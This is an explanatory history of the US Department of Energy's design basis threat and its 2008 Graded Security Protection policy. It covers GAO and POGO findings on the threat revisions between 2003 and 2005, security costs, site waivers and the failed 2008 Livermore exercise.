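# The US Department of Energy's 2008 Graded Security Protection Policy and the Design Basis Threat It Replaced

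## How DOE decides what attack a nuclear site must withstand

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the plants and laboratories where the United States designs, builds, takes apart and stores nuclear weapons. Several of them hold enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a thief to make a bomb. Fences, sensors, vaults and guards with machine guns protect this material, and DOE decides how strong an attack these defenses must stop. It records the decision in a classified document called the design basis threat (DBT).

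DOE called the document the Graded Security Protection (GSP) policy from August 2008 to November 2016. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered the GSP policy the same in concept as the design basis threat it replaced. The main difference recorded in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) is that the GSP policy generally assumed a smaller and less capable attacking force at the sites with the most dangerous material.

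### What a design basis threat specifies

A DBT describes the attackers that a site must be able to beat: how many there are, what they carry, what they know how to do, and whether someone inside is helping them. A companion document, the Adversary Capabilities List, covers their weapons, tools and skills in detail. DOE classifies both because attackers who knew how large a force a site was prepared for could bring a larger one, which the guards might not be able to beat.

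Secrecy also makes the policy hard for outsiders to judge. GAO's auditors have read successive versions, although DOE withheld its drafts from them from May 2002 to May 2003, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004). In their public reports, the auditors can say that one version assumes a larger attacking force than another, but they don't give the numbers.

The phrase "design basis" comes from engineering. Someone who designs a dam picks a flood for it to survive, without predicting that this flood will come or promising that no worse one will. A DBT likewise sets the attack a site must withstand. DOE's estimate of what terrorists might do is in a separate document, the Postulated Threat, which the intelligence agencies write jointly. DOE has traditionally based its DBT on that estimate but can depart from it. In 2003, it chose a smaller attacking force for most of its sites than the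 one in the estimate.

The Postulated Threat estimates what attackers might do, and the DBT sets the force a site must be able to defeat. In the January 2003 Postulated Threat, according to GAO, the agencies judged that an attack would probably come from a relatively small group, though an adversary might send more people if an important strategic goal required it. An intelligence estimate can include both possibilities, but a site manager needs one force to plan against, because the manager has to hire guards and buy armoured vehicles to defeat it. So the DBT is partly a decision about how much defence to pay for. The same concern arose in drafting the Postulated Threat, when, GAO found, the organisations involved argued sharply about both the size of the threat and the resources needed to meet it.

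The Secretary of Energy approves and issues the DBT under the Department of Energy's May 2007 order, *Safeguards and Security Program*. Sites treat it as a baseline and may plan against a worse threat if local or regional threat information indicates one.

### The sites and the offices

In 2010, six DOE sites held Category I nuclear material, the department's highest class, and expected to keep it. Other sites had held it earlier. GAO's 2004 list of sites with the material included Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, and Hanford, a former plutonium plant. The table lists the six sites as GAO described them. The "protected area" is the inner zone where the material is kept.

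| Site | Mission involving nuclear material | Whole site (square miles) | Protected area (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantex Plant, Texas | Assembles and dismantles weapons; stores weapons and surplus plutonium pits (the cores of weapons) | 25 | 389 |
| Y-12 National Security Complex, Tennessee | Makes highly enriched uranium components | 1 | 154 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Researches and designs weapons; makes plutonium pits | 36 | 45 |
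| Nevada Test Site, Nevada | Maintains the ability to test weapons underground; other Category I work | 1,350 | 17 |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Maintains Category I and II quantities of material for DOE activities | 310 | 16 |
| Idaho National Laboratory, Idaho | Researches reactor technology and nuclear fuels | 890 | 9 |

Together the six protected areas cover 630 acres, just under one square mile, on sites that total about 2,600 square miles. DOE defines the attacker once, in Washington, but that attacker poses quite different problems at different sites. In Nevada, an attacker on the ground may have to cross miles of DOE-controlled desert to reach a protected area of 17 acres. At Y-12, the protected area takes up about a quarter of the site, which lies in hilly, wooded country, so the guards have far less room in which to see anyone coming.

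In 2008 DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS) wrote security policy, including the DBT. Three other parts of the department were responsible for the six sites: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that runs the weapons sites, and the offices of Environmental Management and Nuclear Energy. Each kept federal staff at or near its sites. Contractors handled daily operations, and the more than 2,000 guards across the six sites also worked for contractors.

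HSS also inspected the sites, through its Office of Independent Oversight. Under the Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2002), one office had written the policy and another had inspected the sites, but by 2008 HSS did both. NNSA and the other programme offices committed the money and people needed to meet the standard.

### Grading the material

DOE guards some nuclear material more heavily than other material. It sorts special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) into categories I to IV, based on the quantity and how useful the material's present form would be to a bomb-maker. DOE grades that usefulness as an attractiveness level, from A for a finished weapon down to E for material such as highly irradiated fuel or low-enriched uranium.

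The thresholds below come from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023). The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the order that replaced it, kept them unchanged. All quantities are in kilograms, and the uranium columns count only uranium-235.

| Attractiveness level | Plutonium: Category I | II | III | Uranium-235: Category I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
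| A: assembled weapons and test devices | any amount | – | – | any amount | – | – |
| B: pure products (pits, ingots, metal ready for recasting) | 2 or more | 0.4 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 or more | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| C: high-grade materials (oxides, carbides, richer solutions, fuel elements) | 6 or more | 2 to 6 | 0.4 to 2 | 20 or more | 6 to 20 | 2 to 6 |
| D: low-grade materials (weak solutions, residues needing heavy reprocessing) | – | 16 or more | 3 to 16 | – | 50 or more | 8 to 50 |
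| E: all other materials | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Category IV covers smaller amounts at levels B, C and D, and any amount at level E, down to the smallest quantity that a site must report. The plutonium thresholds also apply to uranium-233.

Ten kilograms of uranium-235 in metal ingots is Category I, because ingots are level B, where Category I begins at 5 kilograms. The same amount in oxide powder is only Category II, because the powder is level C, where Category I begins at 20 kilograms. The powder is in a lower level because a thief would first have to turn it into metal.

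A site cannot lower its category simply by dividing its material into small lots. Where a site has metal and oxide together, and at least a Category III amount of metal, DOE's rule counts each kilogram of uranium-235 in oxide as a quarter of a kilogram in metal. Four kilograms in metal and 10 in oxide therefore count as 6.5 kilograms, which is Category I, although each lot alone is Category II. A similar rule, called roll-up, covers lots in different places. If the specified attackers could carry enough Category II material to one spot to make a Category I quantity, and finish their task there, the site has to consider the higher category. The category can therefore depend on the attackers, since a larger or better-equipped force can gather more material.

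The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Planning and Management* (2005), the manual for site security planning, required a site with Category I material to write a full five-year protection plan. It allowed a simpler plan for a site with nothing above Category II, no credible roll-up and no serious sabotage target.

The Department of Energy had been grading protection in this way for almost thirty years when it put the word "graded" in the title of its 2008 policy. The department's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Materials* (1979) already started Category I at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the figures that still apply to metal, and its *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) required protection to rise with the category.

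### What counts as stopping an attack

Given an attacker and a target, DOE still has to say what the guards must achieve. It has three broad strategies.

**Denial** keeps the attackers away from the material. A variant, denial of task, lets them get close but stops them before they can complete their task.

**Containment** accepts that they may reach the material and stops them from leaving with it.

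If the first two fail, guards turn to **recapture or recovery**, which means retaking a building or getting the material back. If the attackers have already left the site, the guards pursue them.

The choice of strategy depends on what attackers could do once inside. According to GAO, attackers who reach Category I material could detonate a weapon at or near its full yield, make an improvised nuclear device, steal material for a weapon to be built elsewhere, or scatter radioactive material. Containment is a reasonable defense against theft, because a thief has to get out again, but not against attackers who intend to set off a nuclear explosion where they find the plutonium. A site where DOE sees that possibility may have to change to a more demanding strategy, which GAO noted also costs more.

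Denial shapes the whole layout of a site. The Department of Energy manual's tactical doctrine called for detecting attackers as far from the target as possible, using barriers to channel them into ground covered by machine guns, and keeping response teams on or close to each target. Guards also had to prepare for denial to fail, so special response teams trained to retake the buildings. If the attackers held hostages while nuclear material was at risk, regaining the material took priority.

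### From the threat to the site plan

Sites apply the DBT through a vulnerability assessment. An analyst takes the attackers from the DBT and the Adversary Capabilities List, identifies the targets, and traces the paths the attackers could take to reach them. The analyst then assigns each obstacle on a path a delay time and a probability of detection. Some of these values come from tests. In one of the manual's sample tables, a detection probability of 0.6 is based on 36 attempts to smuggle a firearm through a portal.

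A sample timeline that the Department of Energy published as a model for analysts shows how quickly an attack on a fictional building could unfold. At time zero, a group of terrorists tries to bluff its way through a badge check, having already mailed its weapons and explosives into the site. The alarm reaches the guards, who begin to move at 25 seconds. At 45 seconds the attackers reach the target building, where an insider opens the door, and by 55 seconds they are gathering material from the vault. The first guard unit is in position at 80 seconds. The attackers leave the building at 110 seconds, and a guard unit engages them at 112. Denial has failed because the attackers had been at the material for 25 seconds before any guards were in position, but containment might still work.

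The results go into the Site Safeguards and Security Plan, a classified five-year document that describes the site's targets, defences and remaining risks. If the site cannot meet the DBT standard, the plan must set priorities for improvement and list the resources needed. The plan also has a budget annex, where a site could give "DBT change" as one of the standard reasons for a funding request. A stronger assumed attacker therefore leads to requests for guards, weapons and construction.

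Force-on-force exercises test whether the plan works. Guards fight a trained team of mock attackers, using laser equipment or dye-marking cartridges instead of live fire. Large exercises accompany inspections and the yearly validation of the site plan. A Category I facility with a denial strategy also had to test its whole protection system at least every three months. A site with several such facilities could rotate the tests, as long as each facility had one within the year. The results feed back into the assessment.

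When a site found its protection so weak that the risk was high, and had no adequate stopgap, it had four hours to report this to the responsible headquarters office and eight hours to submit a plan for correcting it. Formal notice had to reach the Secretary or Deputy Secretary within 24 hours. Only those two could accept a high risk, but an under secretary could accept a moderate one.

### The arithmetic of protection

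The assessment boils down to a probability that the defences will beat the specified attack. In its simplest form:

PE = PI × PN

System effectiveness (PE) is the probability of interruption (PI) multiplied by the probability of neutralisation (PN). PI is the probability that the guards learn of an attack early enough to interrupt it, and PN is the probability that they defeat the attackers if they do. A site with a PI of 0.9 and a PN of 0.8 has a PE of 0.72.

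Interruption depends on detection, which requires a sensor to trip and a person to recognise the alarm as real. If the first has a 0.9 chance and the second a 0.8 chance, the probability of detection is 0.72. Each path also has a critical detection point, after which the guards can no longer arrive in time. If a layer's alarm comes after that point, PI for that layer is zero.

Real sites have several layers, and a later layer helps only when the earlier ones have missed the attackers. For three layers, the Department of Energy's equation comes to:

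PE = PI₁PN₁ + (1 − PI₁)PI₂PN₂ + (1 − PI₁)(1 − PI₂)PI₃PN₃

The subscripts number the layers from the outside in. Suppose the chances of timely detection are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the chances of winning after detection at each layer are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chances of winning fall because later warning leaves less time. The layers contribute 0.45, 0.24 and 0.09, for a total effectiveness of 0.78. If the innermost layer lies beyond the critical detection point, it contributes nothing, however good its sensors are, and effectiveness falls to 0.69, which is why so much of DOE's doctrine is about early warning.

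Effectiveness then feeds into conditional risk, which security analysts usually write as:

R = C × (1 − PE)

R is the conditional risk, and 1 − PE is the chance that the defence fails. C is the consequence of a successful attack, often scored from 0 to 1, with the loss of a weapon or of Category I material at or near 1. The risk is "conditional" because the formula assumes that the attack takes place. A full risk estimate would also multiply by the probability of an attack, which nobody knows how to calculate confidently for a terrorist raid on a weapons plant.

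The DBT affects PN more directly than any other term. Analysts had to derive PN from more than one source, and at least one had to be a force-on-force exercise or one of two approved computer combat simulations, in which the guards fight the attackers that the DBT describes. Suppose a site with a PI of 0.9 has a PN of 0.6 against a large force and 0.9 against a smaller one. Its effectiveness is 0.54 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. With C set at 1, switching to the smaller force lowers conditional risk from 0.46 to 0.19, even though the site's defences have not changed. If DOE enlarges the force instead, a site that passed last year can fail this year with the same defences. Whether such a change makes anyone safer or less safe depends on how well the new description matches the people who might really attack, which the formulas do not include.

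## Three threat baselines in three years, 2001 to 2005

DOE changed the assumed attacker in its DBT three times between May 2003 and November 2005. It raised the threat in 2003, raised it much further in 2004, and lowered it for most sites in 2005. Sites had about three or four years to meet each standard, and DOE twice replaced a standard before its deadline.

### Why the 1999 threat was out of date

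When terrorists attacked on 11 September 2001, DOE was using a DBT it had issued in 1999. DOE had taken the size of the attacking force from the 1998 Postulated Threat, and every site with Category I material had to be able to defeat the same relatively small group. GAO wrote in its April 2004 report that the September attacks pointed to larger groups, larger vehicle bombs, and a broader ambition to cause mass casualties and panic. DOE officials soon realised that the 1999 document was obsolete.

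In 1998 the intelligence agencies had estimated different sizes for the terrorist threats abroad and at home, but 19 hijackers had now operated inside the United States. The hijackers had also been willing to die, and most of the sites that Environmental Management ran relied on containment. At an April 2004 hearing on GAO's findings, Representative Christopher Shays of Connecticut, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, said that DOE had once planned for attackers who needed to get in and out, but that attackers now only needed to get in.

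DOE's first response was to put more guards on duty. Within hours of the attacks, it raised its sites two levels on its security readiness scale, which added nearly 30 measures, such as more vehicle inspections, more badge checks and heavier weapons for the guards. The sites stayed at that level through October 2001 and then came down one level. GAO found that the higher levels cost each site between $18,000 and $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly on overtime. The overtime tired the guards and left them less time to train. Most sites never tested the new measures in computer simulations or force-on-force exercises, so DOE couldn't say how much they would help against a larger group.

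On 3 October 2001 the Secretary of Energy, Spencer Abraham, also tried to change the strategy by ordering every site to plan for denial, but the sites understood the word differently. Some NNSA sites already practised it in the strict sense, while others planned only for denial of task. Some of the sites without a denial strategy estimated that they would need $30 million to $200 million to comply fully, and a security official at one NNSA site thought the site would have to hold as many as 30 full-scale mock attacks a year. The sites never finished carrying out the order.

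### Almost two years of drafting

DOE wanted a new Postulated Threat before it settled on a new DBT. The Defense Intelligence Agency led the work on that estimate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a private watchdog group, lists the FBI, the CIA, DOE and the Department of Defense as the other contributors in *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex*. The agencies planned to finish by April 2002 but did not release the document until January 2003. Officials told GAO that other work after September 2001 had taken up the agencies' time and that arguments among the contributors had added to the delay.

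One of these arguments was over whether September 11 was the work of one group of 19 or 20 people or of four groups of four or five. James Noel, an assistant director at GAO, told Shays's subcommittee that the intelligence community had debated the question. Noel would not discuss in public what this meant for the numbers, but treating the hijackers as one group might lead a planner to prepare a site for about 20 attackers instead of five. Shays thought the attack had so plainly been coordinated that the debate should have lasted about two minutes.

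Meanwhile, DOE worked on its own DBT. In December 2001 it drafted a joint threat statement with the Department of Defense, which the two departments abandoned in 2002 because neither wanted to act without the Postulated Threat. In January 2002 DOE told sites to start planning for more attackers than in 1999, without changing the official standard. It then wrote four drafts of the DBT, in May, August and December 2002 and April 2003. DOE normally allows 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and another 60 for settling disagreements. Headquarters sent the drafts to its programme and field offices, the field offices passed them to the contractors, and the comments came back the same way. The Deputy Secretary signed the final version in May 2003.

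DOE first proposed assuming different forces at different sites in its August 2002 draft, five months before the agencies released the Postulated Threat. It did not take account of the finished estimate until its April 2003 draft. DOE had helped write the estimate and may have known much of what was coming, but it can't have taken the idea from the finished version. This order of events matters for a later dispute.

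GAO considered DOE's search for consensus a key factor in the delay. It did not think late intelligence fully explained the delay, because DOE had been working on the DBT for most of that time. Until May 2003, sites officially had to defeat only the attacking force in the 1999 DBT. Environmental Management's sites kept writing security plans against that force, while NNSA largely stopped writing plans. DOE's inspectors intended to start testing sites against a stronger force, but did so only once before the new DBT came out.

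Officials at all levels of the department told GAO that worry over resources had played a large role in the 2003 DBT. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat that DOE could afford. In an analysis of its earlier DBTs, DOE had itself concluded that political and budget pressures, and an apparent wish to keep guard forces small, had significantly influenced the number of attackers those DBTs assumed.

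### The 2003 baseline

In the May 2003 DBT, DOE assumed that attackers would be well armed, trained in small-unit tactics, able to strike without warning and ready to kill themselves. They might want to steal a weapon or material, set off a nuclear explosion on the site, or release radioactive, chemical or biological substances. The DBT also included aircraft used as flying bombs. DOE left stopping them to other departments and asked its sites to store and handle material in ways that would limit damage from a crash.

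The biggest change was that the number of attackers a site had to plan for now depended on what the site held. DOE called this a "graded threat approach", five years before it put "graded" in the policy's name. The table shows what GAO could publish about it. An improvised nuclear device is a crude bomb that attackers would build at the site from material they found there.

| What the site holds | Attackers it must defeat | Strategy |
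|---|---|---|
| 1999 DBT: any Category I material | One relatively small group, the same size at every site | Varied by site |
| 2003 DBT: nuclear weapons or test devices | A substantially larger group than at other sites, close to the lower end of the range in the Postulated Threat | Denial of task, to prevent theft of a weapon |
| 2003 DBT: other Category I material | A larger group than in 1999, but significantly smaller than in the Postulated Threat | Containment with recapture, or denial if the Secretary decided that attackers could make an improvised nuclear device there |

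Pantex held finished weapons, so it had to prepare for more attackers than sites that made weapon components or stored surplus plutonium. GAO noted that the attacking force for those other sites was about the size DOE had assumed in the early 1980s. That was larger than the 1999 force, so DOE must have lowered its assumed number of attackers between the early 1980s and 1999.

POGO has published figures that GAO could not. According to its 2006 report on two Tennessee sites, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, DOE set the 2003 threat at 1.5 times the level before September 2001, but this was still less than half the number of terrorists in the September 11 attacks. There were 19 hijackers, so the figures imply at most nine attackers in 2003 and at most six before September 2001. POGO did not say which sites the figures applied to, though they fit the smaller of the two forces better.

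DOE also set its first standards for sabotage, which GAO thought were weak. DOE judged the severity of radiological sabotage by the acute radiation dose people would receive. By that measure, an attack could count as minor even if it raised cancer deaths for decades and cost billions of dollars to clean up. For chemical sabotage, DOE told sites to follow industry standards for protection, which GAO had found did not exist.

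### Should material count for less than a weapon?

Officials in DOE's Office of Security, which wrote the DBT, gave GAO three reasons for assuming fewer attackers than the intelligence agencies had. One was their belief that the Postulated Threat applied only to sites with finished weapons and test devices. GAO found that its 1998 and 2003 editions covered both weapons and special nuclear material.

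The officials also saw the agencies' higher numbers as a worst case for the whole world over ten years. DOE was planning for the next five years at US sites, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO replied that the agencies had dropped the distinction between home and abroad in 2003 because of the September 11 attacks, which answers the point about geography but doesn't address the different time frames.

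Finally, the officials regarded the Postulated Threat as a reference guide that DOE could depart from. GAO agreed that the agencies had left such decisions to policy offices. But DOE had always matched the Postulated Threat before, as Noel told Shays's subcommittee, and GAO wanted to know why it had stopped.

The more serious disagreement was about improvised nuclear devices. Some sites with no finished weapons might still hold material that attackers could turn into a nuclear explosion. DOE's own inspectors thought these sites should face the same requirements as sites with weapons, because the worst outcome was the same, and GAO agreed. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, defended the distinction at the April 2004 hearing. He argued that attackers who seized material rather than a finished weapon would still have to build a device. He considered this harder because of the physics and weapons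 design involved, but would not say more in open session.

GAO was concerned with the consequences of a successful attack, while Brooks was concerned with how hard it would be to succeed. Both belong in a risk assessment, but it isn't obvious that either should change the assumed number of attackers. If attackers need longer to build a device, the guards have more time to stop them, and an analyst can account for that in the site's vulnerability assessment without changing the size of the attacking force. Some officials at DOE and the Pentagon objected to the graded approach for roughly this reason and did not want the DBT to vary the number of attackers by target. DOE answered that terrorists would find a finished weapon more attractive, which is at least a reason to expect a larger force where there are weapons.

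Noel wanted DOE to describe the threat first and then, if it could not afford to meet it, say openly how much risk it was accepting. A DBT that already allows for the budget hides the decision to accept that risk. Shays opened the hearing by saying that some people thought "dollar-based threat" was a more accurate name for the DBT. Brooks replied that somebody had no doubt worried about cost, but that cost had not driven the Secretary's decisions. Many officials had told GAO's auditors that affordability was behind the debate, but Noel said the auditors never found anyone who had asked for a smaller force to meet a particular dollar amount.

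DOE gave its sites until October 2006 to meet the 2003 DBT, but most told GAO they would need two to five years. DOE did not issue the Adversary Capabilities List until February 2004, and its first instructions were so unclear that many sites thought inspectors would keep judging them by the 1999 standard until 2006. One NNSA site was about to begin work with special nuclear material under security plans that did not even meet the 1999 DBT, and it postponed the work after DOE's inspectors objected. GAO concluded that some sites should be considered at higher risk under the new DBT than under the old one, because they would not be able to defeat the larger attacking force for several years.

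### The 2004 increase

DOE began revising the 2003 DBT less than a year after issuing it. On 5 April 2004 it directed every site where attackers might make an improvised nuclear device to adopt a denial strategy. On 7 May Abraham announced that the department would re-evaluate the DBT. Danielle Brian, POGO's executive director, welcomed both steps in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before the House Government Reform Subcommittee* but doubted that Abraham could get his plans past DOE's bureaucracy and contractors.

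The new DBT followed in October 2004, though DOE's records differ slightly on the date. The public cover page of the classified order, DOE's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2004), is dated 18 October, while the department's online catalogue entry, *DOE O 470.3, Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2004), gives 1 October as the day of approval. GAO told Congress in July 2005 that DOE had acted because of GAO's own recommendations, criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence data. When Abraham left office, he listed the two DBT revisions among his achievements, along with a near-doubling of security spending, according to Government Executive's *Departing DOE chief describes improvements to nuclear weapons complex* (2005).

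GAO's auditors read the classified order and described the new threat as significantly larger than any before it. DOE also required stronger protection strategies and gave the sites four years, until October 2008, to comply in full. GAO's Gene Aloise put the likely cost at about $400 million to $600 million in testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *DOE/ESE Security* (2006). His estimate covered only the five non-NNSA sites with Category I material: Savannah River, Hanford, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two neighbouring Idaho sites that DOE merged in February 2005.

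GAO visited all five sites for its July 2005 report and interviewed 105 guards, about a tenth of the force there. It picked them at random at each site so that managers could not choose who spoke, but it did not treat their answers as representative of all guards. Most were confident about their existing job. 102 said that they and their colleagues understood what to do in an attack, and 65 rated their force's readiness as high. Records showed that 103 had met the fitness standard for their position.

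They were much less confident about the new attackers in the 2004 DBT. Of the 105, 74 said they were not at all confident that they could defeat this threat. Some expected the attackers to outgun and overwhelm them.

Their accounts of training and equipment help to explain this. Of the 84 guards who said they had taken part in a force-on-force exercise, 38 called the exercises unrealistic. Some said that safety rules kept them from running up stairs, climbing fences or driving above the speed limit. DOE did not track which guards took part, but its 2004 review found that the average guard participated in one only once every four to six years. Sixty-six of the 105 guards said their radios were not always dependable. Only one of the five sites had armoured vehicles, whereas every NNSA site with Category I material had them.

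DOE's plan for closing the gap had three parts: better guards, better technology and fewer places to defend.

A classified DOE review in June 2004 had concluded that the guards were organised more for industrial security and keeping order than for fighting off a paramilitary attack. Abraham proposed turning them into an "elite force" with training and capabilities like those of the military's Special Forces, and a DOE working group suggested that they might eventually become federal employees. This would require DOE to change its fitness and safety rules, guard contracts and union agreements, and to find other work or a decent retirement for guards who could not meet the new standard. Officials expected the change to take about five years and to bring its full benefit in fiscal year 2010, well after the October 2008 deadline.

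DOE hoped that better sensors and weapons would let guards detect and fight attackers from farther away, so that sites would need fewer new guards. Between October 2004 and April 2005, its security office sent teams to sites for about two weeks at a time to try out the options. At least two of the five sites were considering machine guns that a guard could fire remotely from a secure position. But the department had not yet worked out how to coordinate its spending on such equipment. It requested $14.5 million for its main technology programme in fiscal year 2006, about 1 percent of its security budget.

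The five sites depended most on consolidation, which meant having less material to guard or fewer places to guard it in. Savannah River planned to move its Category I material from three areas into one, which would free more than 100 guards and could save over $100 million of the cost of meeting the 2004 DBT. Hanford had planned to send most of its material to Savannah River, but DOE postponed the shipments because Savannah River could not store some of it in its existing form. Hanford now faced about $85 million a year in extra costs to protect the material where it was. At Oak Ridge, DOE intended to dilute uranium-233 into a form less useful to a bomb-maker, but two of its offices could not agree on who would pay for security during the work, which was due to end in 2012.

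NNSA was relying on the same three measures. *Design Basis Threat*, a public NNSA web page, described a "second" DBT as a significant increase over the first and listed tactical training, detection farther from the fence line and consolidation among the agency's responses. GAO doubted that any of these measures would be ready by October 2008 without a single department-wide plan. DOE accepted GAO's recommendations, but it responded to the one for such a plan by listing its separate efforts on guards, technology and material, and offered no overall plan.

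### The 2005 reduction

The sites had to send DOE their plans for meeting the 2004 DBT by 29 July 2005, and their first progress reports were due within three months of that date. DOE replaced the 2004 DBT a month after the deadline for those reports. DOE was so far behind its own timetable that its Office of Inspector General was still reporting on the 2003 DBT in October 2005, in *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (2005).

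DOE approved the new DBT on 29 November 2005, under Samuel Bodman, who had succeeded Abraham as Secretary that year. The Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2005) is again just a cover page with a date and a distribution contact, and does not explain what changed or why.

The best-known description of the change came from POGO in October 2006. It said Bodman had cut the number of attackers most sites had to prepare for by about 25 percent, including at sites where attackers might be able to make an improvised nuclear device, and had brought the standard back towards the 2003 level. Pantex and the office that transports nuclear weapons stayed at the 2004 level. Sites had until 2008 to comply.

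POGO is the only source for the 25 percent figure. The trade journalist George Lobsenz repeated it in *Defense Daily* in August 2008 but credited POGO with the disclosure. A July 2007 GAO briefing that POGO obtained listed 2005 among the years in which the DBT had changed substantially. This supports the claim of a major revision but does not confirm its size or direction.

POGO said that DOE had weakened the standard because of the cost of meeting it, and that internal emails showed the department ignoring staff who proposed saving money by moving the material to fewer sites instead. GAO's findings make consolidation look reasonable, since Savannah River alone expected it to save over $100 million. They also show its limits, because Hanford's material was stuck in Washington State for reasons that an Energy Secretary could not quickly resolve.

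DOE's side is harder to document. Lobsenz reported that some DOE officials had questioned the intelligence agencies' work on particular sites. These officials believed the agencies had overstated or poorly understood the threat, which left some sites with requirements that were too strict. He gave this as background to the 2008 policy and did not tie it to Bodman's decision. He also wrote that DOE and Congress had "recoiled" at the expense of meeting the higher standard. The two explanations are compatible, since a large expense gives officials good reason to re-examine the threat estimate behind it.

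Some of the evidence is consistent with security reasons for the cut. Bodman kept Pantex and the weapons convoys at the higher level, following the same distinction between weapons and material that Brooks had defended in 2004. But doubts about particular sites would more naturally have led to changes that varied by site than to a cut of about a quarter at nearly all of them. DOE had also raised the threat only 13 months earlier, in October 2004, citing a new review of intelligence.

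Shays used the phrase "dollar-based threat" about the 2003 DBT in April 2004, 19 months before Bodman's cut. DOE had just raised the threat, and the complaint then was that it had not raised it enough. The phrase is now associated with the 2005 version, which Lobsenz wrote that "some wags" called the "dollar-based threat".

| Baseline | Change in the assumed attackers | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
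| May 2003 | Up from 1999, with a larger force at sites that handle weapons than at other Category I sites | October 2006 | GAO, from the classified text; GAO for the deadline |
| October 2004 | Up significantly from 2003 | October 2008 | GAO, from the classified text |
| November 2005 | Down about 25 percent from 2004, except at Pantex and in weapons transport | 2008 | POGO; Department of Energy for the date of issue |

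## Costs, waivers and a failed test, 2006 to mid-2008

Only one of DOE's six long-term Category I sites met the November 2005 DBT on schedule, even though DOE was spending far more on security than it had before September 2001. GAO found that department-wide spending on guards and physical security systems rose almost 60 percent in constant dollars from fiscal year 2001 to fiscal year 2008, when it reached $862 million. That implies spending of roughly $540 million in fiscal year 2001. Most sites had met only the 2003 DBT with this money, so meeting the 2005 DBT would have required additional spending.

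### Why guards cost so much

Adding guards to meet a larger attacking force was expensive. Guards took slightly more than half of DOE's security funding for its sites in fiscal year 2008. Keeping one guard at one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and training. At $24 an hour, about the top rate for a mobile guard at the time, that post costs around $210,000 a year in base pay. Sites also relied heavily on overtime, which GAO found could account for up to about half of a guard's pay for hours worked.

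DOE's plan for an "elite force" of guards raised costs further because sites needed extra shifts to cover posts while guards trained as a unit. The plan also caused trouble with the unions. Guards in mobile combat roles had to run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds, while those defending fixed posts had to run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds. Pantex at first put all its guard positions in the mobile combat category, which could have disqualified many of its existing guards. Worries about this contributed to a 44-day strike there in 2007, and the settlement let some guards meet the easier standard. NNSA's sites received no dedicated money for the new training until fiscal year 2009, which began in October 2008.

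### Sites that DOE excused

In June 2006 NNSA told Congress that Lawrence Livermore would meet the 2005 DBT. In October 2007 it declared the laboratory a "non-enduring" site for Category I and II material, meaning it planned to remove the material. The Acting Deputy Secretary of Energy agreed on 7 March 2008, and Livermore then had to meet only the 2003 DBT. According to GAO, DOE suspended planned upgrades to the Superblock, the facility that held the material, and put the money towards the removal. The guards still had to follow a denial-of-task strategy until the removal was complete.

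DOE and NNSA reasoned that faster removal was worth the risk of going without the upgrades. Not fortifying a building that will soon be empty makes financial sense, but the plutonium would take more than four years to remove and would be just as useful to a bomb-maker during that time.

POGO reported the waiver on 17 March 2008 and argued that Livermore could not have met the 2005 standard anyway. The laboratory covers about one square mile, and houses stood up to its fences, some of them 300 yards from the Superblock. That left no room to place sensors farther out, as other sites were doing. The streets also gave attackers cover they would not have on miles of open country road. POGO said the laboratory held about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and that roughly seven million people lived within 50 miles.

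POGO told Lobsenz that DOE had granted Hanford a similar waiver from the 2005 DBT. That account fits DOE's plan to send most of Hanford's material to Savannah River. GAO noted in January 2010 that Hanford had recently shipped out its most valuable Category I material.

More surprisingly, POGO said that DOE had waived even the 2003 DBT at Y-12, although the site was the country's main store of highly enriched uranium and would keep that role. POGO expected Y-12 to meet the 2005 DBT only after a new storage building, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, opened. But DOE had told Congress in 2007 that all its sites could meet the 2003 DBT. GAO checked the six long-term sites, including Y-12, and found that five had approved security plans for the 2003 DBT and the sixth had gone on to meet the 2005 version. A site could have an approved plan and still have a waiver for one building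 or requirement, but neither POGO nor GAO publicly described such an arrangement. The Y-12 waiver is therefore less certain than the one for Livermore, which GAO confirmed from a DOE memorandum.

### The Livermore exercise

Livermore also had an approved plan for the 2003 DBT, and NNSA had accepted an exercise in December 2006 as proof that the plan worked. In September 2007 NNSA's office at Livermore rated the laboratory's security satisfactory in every area. DOE's inspectors arrived on 15 April 2008 and ran a force-on-force exercise that simulated the attackers described in the 2003 DBT. They gave the guards the lowest of three possible ratings, "significant weakness".

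The guards did well when inspectors tested them individually, but they fought poorly as a team. GAO reported that they failed to take the fighting positions in their response plan, communicated badly, and were too slow to put on chemical masks. Their commanders did not direct them effectively. The laboratory had not held a full exercise since December 2006, although DOE required one every year. The staff running the exercise were also out of practice, and they did not pass on information about simulated explosions that might have changed the result.

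The most embarrassing failure involved a truck-mounted machine gun that could fire 4,000 rounds a minute. NNSA had shown it to the press in 2006, when Linton Brooks, then its head, said that terrorists who came to Livermore would "come here for failure rather than success". According to POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle*, the hydraulic system that raised the gun from inside the truck broke down, so the guards could not have fired it. GAO reported numerous technical problems but did not name this one.

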